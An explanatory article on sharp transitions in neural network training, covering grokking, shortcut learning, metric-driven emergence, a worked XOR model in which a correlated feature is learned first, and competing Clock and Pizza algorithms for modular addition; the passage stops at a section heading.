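# Sudden improvements in neural networks: telling the intended rule from a correlated solution

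## What a sudden improvement shows and what it leaves open

Neural networks learn by changing their internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on a set of training examples. The average error usually falls smoothly, but performance on a single task sometimes stays near the level of guessing for a long time and then rises steeply. Such a rise is a sharp transition, a large change in a measured behaviour within a short stretch of training. It may mark the moment when the network learned the rule its designers had in mind, as researchers often conclude, but the rise would look the same if the network had learned a different rule that gives the same answers on every example in the test.

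### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The inputs represented each number as a separate arbitrary symbol, so they didn't show that 5 follows 4. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It was trained on a random half of the entries, and the other half was used to measure held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen examples drawn in the same way as the training examples.

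The network answered nearly all its training examples correctly before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the held-out half was still at chance, about 1 in 97 for this table, and had changed little by step 100,000. It came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late rise grokking. The rise looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, but in plain step counts the stretch between the first signs of generalisation and near-perfect accuracy can take up nine tenths of the run, so the curve is better evidence of a delay than of a sudden change.

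The length of the delay depends on the training setup. For this run, the researchers left out weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. On the same table, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries available for training, removing one per cent of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves rise almost together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised their examples but did not generalise within the step limit, even with 95 per cent of the table.

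In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that grokking has appeared mostly on small algorithmic datasets and is not a practical concern in training frontier models. It is attractive as a test case because the experimenter knows the right answer to every possible input.

### Rules that agree on the training data

The intended rule is the function or goal the designers wanted the model to learn. A correlated solution, or shortcut, is a different function or goal that agrees with the intended rule on most or all training inputs. Conflict inputs are inputs on which the two give different answers.

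In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these pictures, since the network could go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, as the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position. This was an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the inputs were drawn differently from the training examples. A star in the top left corner is a conflict input for shape and position.

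A model can miss the intended rule in two ways. It may compute a different function, as the star-and-moon network did, and then its output will differ from the rule's on at least one possible input. Or it may compute the same function through a different internal mechanism, which can't be detected by testing inputs because the outputs are always the same.

The division table makes it unusually easy to separate which function a network has learned from how the network computes it. The training half and the held-out half together contain every possible input, so a network that is right on both has learned the intended function. Its method is still unknown, and researchers who analyzed networks trained on modular addition found more than one correct algorithm. No test covers all possible pictures or sentences, so for those inputs both the function and the mechanism remain in doubt.

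A mechanism matters even if no input can reveal it, partly because two mechanisms that are equivalent in the finished network can still respond differently when someone trains it further or alters part of it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. It hypothesises that networks often hold several redundant mechanisms for one concept, each active in different contexts, and that these become entangled with mechanisms for other things, so behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

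### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle which function a model computes

Suppose the intended rule and a shortcut disagree on a fraction *d* of inputs from the test distribution. On the remaining inputs they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies differ by at most *d*.

A test of *n* independently drawn items contains no conflict inputs with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For *d* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this probability is about 37 per cent, and on such a test a model that follows the shortcut gets exactly the same score as one that follows the intended rule. A test needs about 3,000 items to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one conflict input, and one is little help because real models also make stray errors. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the score on a 1,000-item test has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points from sampling noise alone,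 while the shortcut changes the expected score by at most 0.1 points.

If *d* is zero, as with the stars and moons, a larger test does not help. A sudden jump from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent excludes the same shortcuts as a slow climb to the same level. High held-out accuracy excludes many solutions, including pure memorisation and any rule that often disagrees with the intended one, but it cannot exclude a rule that rarely disagrees with it.

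The shortcut may even score higher than the intended rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so in such pictures the ink can predict cancer better than the lesion's appearance does. In other cases the training data do not favour either rule. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights or data order. Models that performed equally well on held-out data behaved differently on tests for particular weaknesses, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health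 records. A finding about what one model learned may therefore not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed.

Conflict inputs, on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers, make the two easy to tell apart. On twenty such inputs with two possible answers each, the intended rule scores twenty and the shortcut scores zero. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar test, the contrastive evaluation, in which the tester changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. In both tests, someone has to think of the shortcut first, and a good result rules out only the alternatives that the tester thought of. A model may also fail on strange inputs just because they are unfamiliar, so it matters whether its wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would give. The same problem with goals instead of functions is called goal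 misgeneralisation, in which a model trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

### Tools for looking inside a network

To find the mechanism, researchers have to examine activations, the numbers a network's layers compute for a given input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and reviews the main tools and their weaknesses.

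A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the position of the star, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have learned a shortcut by picking up something merely correlated with its target. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A failed probe proves little, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

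The logit lens is used on language models, whose last step turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The lens applies this step to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favour if the computation stopped there. This can locate the layer at which an answer first becomes readable. However, earlier layers may store information in another format, and a token that is readable through the lens may not contribute to the final output.

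Activation patching tests whether some of a network's activations affect its output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces those activations with ones from another input, and sees whether the output changes. Suppose the star-and-moon network is given a star in the top right corner, and the researcher patches in activations from a star in the top left. If the answer flips to "moon", the patched activations carry information about position and the answer depends on it. The result holds for the layer, component and inputs the researcher chose. Barez and colleagues also warn that an intervention can work through pathways other than the one the researcher intended.

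If removing or disabling a component (ablation) makes performance collapse, the network needed that component for the task. If performance holds, the network may still have been using the component, because networks often have redundant pathways that take over. To test whether a circuit (the part of a network that carries out a given mechanism) is enough by itself, researchers replace the activations everywhere else with those from a corrupted input and check whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. A second mechanism could account for some of the rest, so inputs handled outside the circuit are a sensible place to look for conflict inputs.

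### When the metric makes the jump

Some sudden improvements result from how answers are scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this about abilities that seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the metric gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, accuracy is *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, accuracy is 3 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.7, 59 per cent at 0.9 and 95 per cent at 0.99. The arithmetic is the same whether *p* rises with model size or over training steps. The errors are not actually independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves they measured had the predicted shape.

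"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric can make a gradual improvement look sudden, using models of the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved gradually when scored by the number of wrong tokens. A larger test set showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

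Others replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, on which it finds discontinuities that the choice of metric does not explain. It also objects to the statistic used in part of the BIG-Bench analysis, because for four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the statistic is far below the threshold for a jump.

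Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25 per cent until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. They found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct option instead. The Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities, also showed a bend there, although it had already been improving. Du and colleagues discount this earlier improvement because a lower Brier score does not always mean better answers. Either way, performance rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

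Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and the clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss. A curve with one run per model size therefore jumps whenever neighbouring runs land in different clusters, even if the chance of success is rising gradually.

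They again found two clusters when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture with 10 per cent MMLU questions. One cluster scored near zero and the other 25 per cent or more, so they differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The split also appeared in the continuous loss. A jump can therefore be real by the strictest choice of metric and still consist largely of learning the answer format, rather than the exam knowledge a reader of the chart would assume.

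Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking looks less striking in curves of loss than in curves of accuracy. In the division experiment, though, the held-out loss rose until about step 100,000 and only then began its second descent, so a continuous measure also shows a late change. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, argue that a steep curve at one problem size cannot establish a phase transition in the sense used in physics. They repeated modular addition over many table sizes, with 50 seeds for each condition, and measured how far the network's internal representations concentrate in a few directions. As the share of the table available for training grew, this concentration changed more sharply for larger tables, and the change was centred on a similar share, around 0.4, across sizes. Their statistical comparison gave strong evidence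 against a smooth crossover. This result describes how the outcome of training depends on the amount of data, not how abruptly a single run changes.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

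## A solvable model in which the shortcut is learned first

A network's sudden improvement can appear whichever metric is used and still come from learning a shortcut. A task small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

### A label that neither input predicts alone

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, written as +1 or −1. The intended rule is that the label is their product, *y* = x₁x₂, which is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. This is the logical function exclusive-or (XOR) in another notation. The data also contain a third feature, *s*, which agrees with *y* with probability (1 + *r*)/2. When *r* = 0, *s* is another fair coin flip, and when *r* = 1, it is a copy of the label.

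For quantities that are +1 or −1 equally often, correlation is the average of their product. The product of x₁ and *y* is x₁²x₂ = x₂, which averages zero, so x₁ has zero correlation with *y*. The same argument applies to x₂. The product of *s* and *y* is +1 with probability (1 + *r*)/2 and −1 otherwise, so their correlation is *r*.

A linear model with output *f* = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃*s* starts with all weights close to zero and is trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the average of (*y* − *f*) times that weight's input. Since *f* is almost zero at the start, these averages are close to the three correlations above (0, 0 and *r*), so only the weight on *s* changes much. A network with a hidden layer can represent the product x₁x₂, but if its units respond smoothly to their inputs, it is nearly linear while its weights are tiny, so it also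 learns to use only *s* at first.

With *r* = 0.9, predicting the label from *s* alone gives 95 per cent held-out accuracy. Accuracy drops to 50 per cent if a tester makes *s* independent of the label, and to 5 per cent if the tester reverses the correlation. The XOR rule scores 100 per cent on all three tests. A researcher who saw only the rise from 50 to 95 per cent, and who expected a few mislabelled examples, could easily think the task was solved.

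Real datasets contain many features like *s*. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Which features are easy to learn depends partly on the architecture. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

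### Why the rise is steep

In a network with a hidden layer, the influence of *s* on the output is a product of two weights, one leading into a hidden unit and one leading out. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow exponentially. If both start at 0.001 and double every 100 steps, each is 0.064 at step 600 and 0.51 at step 900. Their product rises from 0.004 to 0.26 between those steps, so nearly all of its increase comes in the last third of the period. Accuracy jumps once this product outweighs the random contributions of the other small weights.

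Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for linear networks with one hidden layer. If *u* is the product of the two weights and *c* the correlation between a feature and the output, then with time in suitable units

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*c* − *u*).

The solution is an S-shaped curve that stays flat, rises steeply and levels off at *c*. Doubling the correlation roughly halves the time this takes. The starting size of the weight affects the time only through its logarithm. In the example above, a starting weight ten times smaller would delay the rise by about 330 steps. A nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues trained on the same task followed similar curves, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

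The correlation *c* is the only property of the data in this equation, so a shortcut and an intended rule with the same correlation produce the same curve.

Extra layers can lengthen the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that its length is inversely proportional to the overall correlation between inputs and output, which is *r* in the XOR task. With two layers of small initial weights, the plateau again grows logarithmically as the weights shrink. With three such layers, making the weights ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer, and with four, a hundred times longer. The proof assumes smooth units, squared loss and a class of target functions that does not include XOR, so it applies here only by analogy. It also requires a correlation above zero, which XOR without *s* does not have.

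The order in which a network learns features is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, measure simplicity by the number of units a solution needs (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). In their account, each plateau lies near a saddle, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although better solutions exist. Training moves the weights from one saddle towards another at which the network effectively uses more units. The network learns the intended rule first only if that rule is the simpler one. Models that track permutations, for example, can learn parity before the full state. The same architectures can improve smoothly, without these steps, when their initial weights are larger.

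### The proof for a two-layer network

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. These units are not close to linear no matter how small their weights are, so the argument above does not apply to them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) follows a two-layer ReLU network through its whole training.

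The inputs have *m* features, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two of them, a third is the shortcut, and the rest are noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers at once, estimating the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network cannot improve by memorising examples. The loss is logistic, which gives almost no weight to examples the network already answers correctly and confidently. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, without a shortcut, a network of this kind learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to *m*.

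The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. The shortcut must also be extremely strong. The share of conflict inputs, *q* = (1 − *r*)/2, must be much smaller than 1/log *m*, so these inputs become vanishingly rare as the number of features grows.

Training then goes through three phases. In a very short first phase, the weight from *s* to each hidden unit takes the same sign as that unit's outgoing weight. In the second phase, the shortcut grows exponentially. The XOR feature can also grow exponentially, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*m*, because x₁ and x₂ jointly affect a ReLU unit only when the other inputs nearly cancel and leave it close to its switching point. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is *s* on almost every input.

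The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confident on the inputs where *s* is right, so those inputs contribute little to the gradient of the logistic loss, and the conflict inputs are too rare to make up for the lost signal. As a result, the growth of the XOR feature is exponentially suppressed. After about as many steps as XOR alone would need, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on inputs where *s* agrees with the label and zero on conflict inputs, where the network gives the shortcut's answer. The probability of this outcome tends to one as *m* grows, so trying other seeds would not help.

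The phases also appear in a simulation far from the theoretical limit. With 100 features, ten hidden units and *r* = 0.8, the shortcut dominated and the XOR feature stayed small throughout the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar plotted.

### A second jump

The theorem does not determine what happens if *r* stays at 0.9 as the number of features grows. A network that uses only *s* does best at 95 per cent confidence, where the shortcut stops growing. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated how much of the gradient towards the intended feature remains at that point. The fraction is 4*q*(1 − *q*), or 1 − *r*², which is 19 per cent for *r* = 0.9, 2 per cent for *r* = 0.99 and zero for a perfect shortcut. If the shortcut is imperfect, the intended feature can still grow, but more slowly.

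Simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar are consistent with this account. With weaker shortcuts, the weights on *s* rose and then shrank, and around step 500 several hidden units learned XOR. The network eventually classified the conflict inputs correctly too. Its units had split into two groups, one for XOR and one for *s*, and the *s* group remained. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. Their supporting calculation follows a single idealised unit. If its XOR weight starts at 0.001, XOR overtakes the shortcut after a training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of about 27 for *r* = 0.9 and about 147 for *r* = 0.99.

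Qiu and colleagues had already found much the same in experiments with harder Boolean rules. In one, the label was the product of ten inputs and the shortcut was the product of four others. Their networks eventually fitted the intended rule even when the shortcut agreed with it on 99 per cent of the examples, and again separate groups of units handled the rule and the shortcut. Strong shortcuts could still be read from the hidden layer after long training, even with regularisation, which penalises large weights.

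Ordinary training does little to make the network discard *s*. As long as the network is not completely certain of its XOR answer, putting some weight on a feature that is right 95 per cent of the time lowers the loss. Choosing settings by held-out performance may not help either. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, for linear regression, the regularisation strength with the lowest held-out loss lies in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and more regularisation would increase that reliance.

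Suppose held-out accuracy at *r* = 0.9 stays at 95 per cent for a long time and then suddenly climbs to 100. This small second rise is better evidence for the intended rule than the large first one. No rule based on *s* alone can exceed 95 per cent, so the network must be using something else. All eight combinations of x₁, x₂ and *s* occur in the data, so a perfect score means that the network computes XOR on them. On the conflict inputs alone, accuracy rises from 0 to 100 per cent over the same period.

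A network can answer conflict inputs correctly while *s* still affects its output. On these inputs, the two groups of units push the output in opposite directions, and the answer is right only because the XOR group is stronger. Noise in x₁, or further training on data where *s* is always right, could make the answer wrong again. A tester could check whether the network is less confident on conflict inputs than on others, or disable the units for *s* and measure how much the output changes.

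In a task without a known rule, the solution learned later may also be a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a solution plus the number needed to correct its predictions on every training example. In the XOR task at *r* = 0.9, relying on *s* takes about 0.29 extra bits per example. If the XOR rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description beyond about 3,500 examples.

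More data can also lead away from the intended rule. In tests on handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues added a colour as a simple shortcut and a set of small watermarks as a complicated one. Their theory predicts that a network will use the colour when it has little data and the digit's shape when it has more. With more still, it will memorise the watermarks, because they carry information about the label that the shape lacks. The networks they trained followed this order. These results compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not successive steps of one run, but they mean that a late improvement need not be a move towards the intended rule.

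### Deeper networks and other optimisers

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers two layers, Boolean inputs and a single shortcut. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental. Qiu and colleagues report the same behaviour when they add layers. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, on photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. During training they also showed it the birds and the backgrounds separately. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network that quickly learned the colour of digits and came to rely on their shape only later.

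Fazla and Hashemi also prove that the shortcut dominates early on if its strength, multiplied by *r*, exceeds the strength of the intended feature. Their proof uses an approximation in which a network's internal features barely change, so it can explain the order of learning but not the steep growth from small weights.

The shortcut is not always learned first. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, in which learning each simple term helps with the next, more complex one. On these, the networks learned the shortcut and the intended rule at the same time. The order matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which looks for conflict inputs among the mistakes of a briefly trained model. Qiu and colleagues found that this worked when the shortcut clearly came first. On the staircase task, the inputs it flagged matched the true conflict inputs poorly, with an overlap below one half.

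The choice of optimiser also affects how much a network relies on the shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on Boolean data of the kind Qiu and colleagues introduced. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple shortcut, while those trained with Adam made more use of the intended feature. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, so a theorem about SGD is not enough to predict how long a shortcut will dominate in them.

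## Modular addition: several correct algorithms behind one accuracy curve

The data for addition modulo a prime contain no extra feature like *s* in the XOR task. As with the division table, once a network gets every entry right, only its method is in doubt. Researchers understand the mechanism better here than in any other case of grokking, but they have revised their description of it more than once.

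### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs, using the whole training set at every step. The network soon answered its training examples perfectly, but held-out accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

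To find the network's method, the researchers took the vectors it had learned for its 113 input symbols and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. Waves at six frequencies made up nearly all of these vectors, and the later layers made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sine and a cosine wave at frequency *k* together place each number *t* on a circle, at the angle *wt* with *w* = 2π*k*/113. The input symbols carried no information about order, so the network had learned this arrangement from the sums alone.

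On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network can do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention layer, which brings the two inputs together, and a layer of 512 ReLU units compute the products on the right. The output step then gives every candidate answer *c* a score, called a logit, proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The network adds these scores over its five frequencies.

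The sum 60 + 70 = 130 is 17 modulo 113. If a circle is divided into 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, then at frequency 14 the number *t* sits at position 14*t* modulo 113. That puts 60 at position 49 and 70 at position 76. These positions add up to 125, which wraps to 12, the position of 17. So 17 gets the highest possible score, 1, but 25 is next to it at position 11 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 17 again scores 1, but 25 is almost opposite it and scores −0.990. Over these two frequencies, 17 totals 2 and 25 totals about 0.01. If all five frequencies had equal strength, 17 would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.6.

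Several tests supported this circuit. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the held-out loss. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed simple functions of a single frequency, and replacing them with those functions left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Four more networks with different seeds had the same kind of circuit, each with its own three or four frequencies.

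### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Because they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could define progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that track how far a mechanism has formed. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that belong to the sum *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, and measured the loss with those alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should have little effect on a network that memorises but sharply raise the loss of one that relies on rotation.

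| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The accuracy curves barely moved for 8,000 steps while the network replaced one way of answering its training examples with another. Held-out accuracy stayed low because the memorising weights still added wrong contributions on unseen inputs. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies in the logits, held-out accuracy rose earlier than in the full network. Held-out accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised solution, after the general circuit had formed. In the other four networks, memorisation also took about 1,400 steps, but the later phases came at different times.

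The two losses can track a network's progress only in retrospect, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that tries all 56 distinct frequencies, but they had no way to predict when the jump would come. The losses also depend on one particular algorithm, and a network can jump late without forming the expected circuit, as the section on two-step questions about facts describes. Even on this task, a falling restricted loss shows that the right waves are present in the output but doesn't show how the network multiplied sines and cosines to get them.

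### Why training abandons a solution that already works

At step 1,400 the network already had a nearly perfect training score, so something other than training errors must have favoured the rotation circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to the size of the weights each circuit needs. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

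On this account, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which they could set these properties by hand. When the general circuit had both properties, the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the loss never fell. When the general and memorising circuits learned at the same speed, the loss fell without delay.

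The theory also implies that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new example, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, because there is no rule to generalise. They needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit needed weights of the same size at every dataset size. However, the size needed varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorising circuits could reach a given logit with smaller weights than general ones.

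Two of the predictions concerned an effect the researchers called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until they had generalised, then continued training on a small part of it. Below the critical size, memorisation is the more efficient solution, so accuracy on the removed entries should collapse even though the network sees nothing new. Accuracy did collapse, with a sharp change from high to almost none as the size of the remaining dataset decreased. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Similar experiments on other tasks showed the same pattern.

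The fourth prediction was that a network trained near the critical dataset size might settle on a mixture of both circuits and rise late to a middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues named semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six ended this way, including one with 83 per cent held-out accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, so semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

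The theory's main gap is that it doesn't explain why grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the division experiment by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits. The theory also doesn't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

An efficient solution also need not follow the intended rule. Training would equally favor a shortcut that fit every training example with smaller weights. In modular addition the efficient solution happens to be correct, but ungrokking shows that even this depends on the training set, since a network that has learned the right function can lose it through further training on correct examples.

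### Clock and Pizza

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network must multiply functions of one input by functions of the other. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies quantities computed from the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on addition modulo 59 with normal attention and others with attention fixed at a constant, which leaves ReLU units as the only way to combine the inputs nonlinearly. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, and both could place the numbers on circles, but the fixed-attention network that they examined in detail used a different method.

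They named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. Points on opposite sides of the centre count as the same, which calls for absolute values rather than multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, one handling positive numbers and the other negative.

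The method has a weak point. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre itself, which lies on every line, so it says nothing about the sum. For pairs that are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is faint. This shows up in the formula for the logits. For one frequency they are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

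The extra factor depends on the difference between the two input numbers. A Pizza network can still answer correctly for every pair of inputs if it uses several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues measured this with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They took the logits of the correct answers, measured how much they varied among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, and divided by the variation over all pairs. A value near zero means that the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with normal attention 0.85. A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for *a* and for *b*. The midpoint depends equally on both vectors, so the responses should match in a Pizza, while multiplication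 generally makes them differ. The network with fixed attention scored 99 per cent and the one with normal attention 33 per cent.

The researchers found stronger evidence by altering two networks that had given the same answers on every input. When they cut the input vectors down to a single circle, the network with fixed attention failed on pairs whose two numbers differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. It got 33 per cent of all pairs right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. The network with normal attention still got every pair right with three.

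Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between these extremes. At a fixed width, the measurements changed sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like at a certain strength, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks gave intermediate values and may have used both methods on different circles. Many fitted neither description. By the researchers' criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged their numbers in circles, as did about a tenth of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not analyse the remaining algorithms in detail.

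The case shows how an explanation can pass demanding tests and still be too general. Nanda and colleagues had established that their networks used a few frequencies, that the logits were close to sums of cosines and that removing these frequencies destroyed performance. A Pizza network would pass similar tests. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Pizza network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent. Until someone had written down the second algorithm, this comparison was impossible, and 75 per cent could have looked like decent support for the Clock.

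The original analysis may still be right about its own network, which had normal attention and logits that fitted the Clock formula well. But it was wrong to assume that similar networks with the same accuracy would use the same method.

### One algorithm or two

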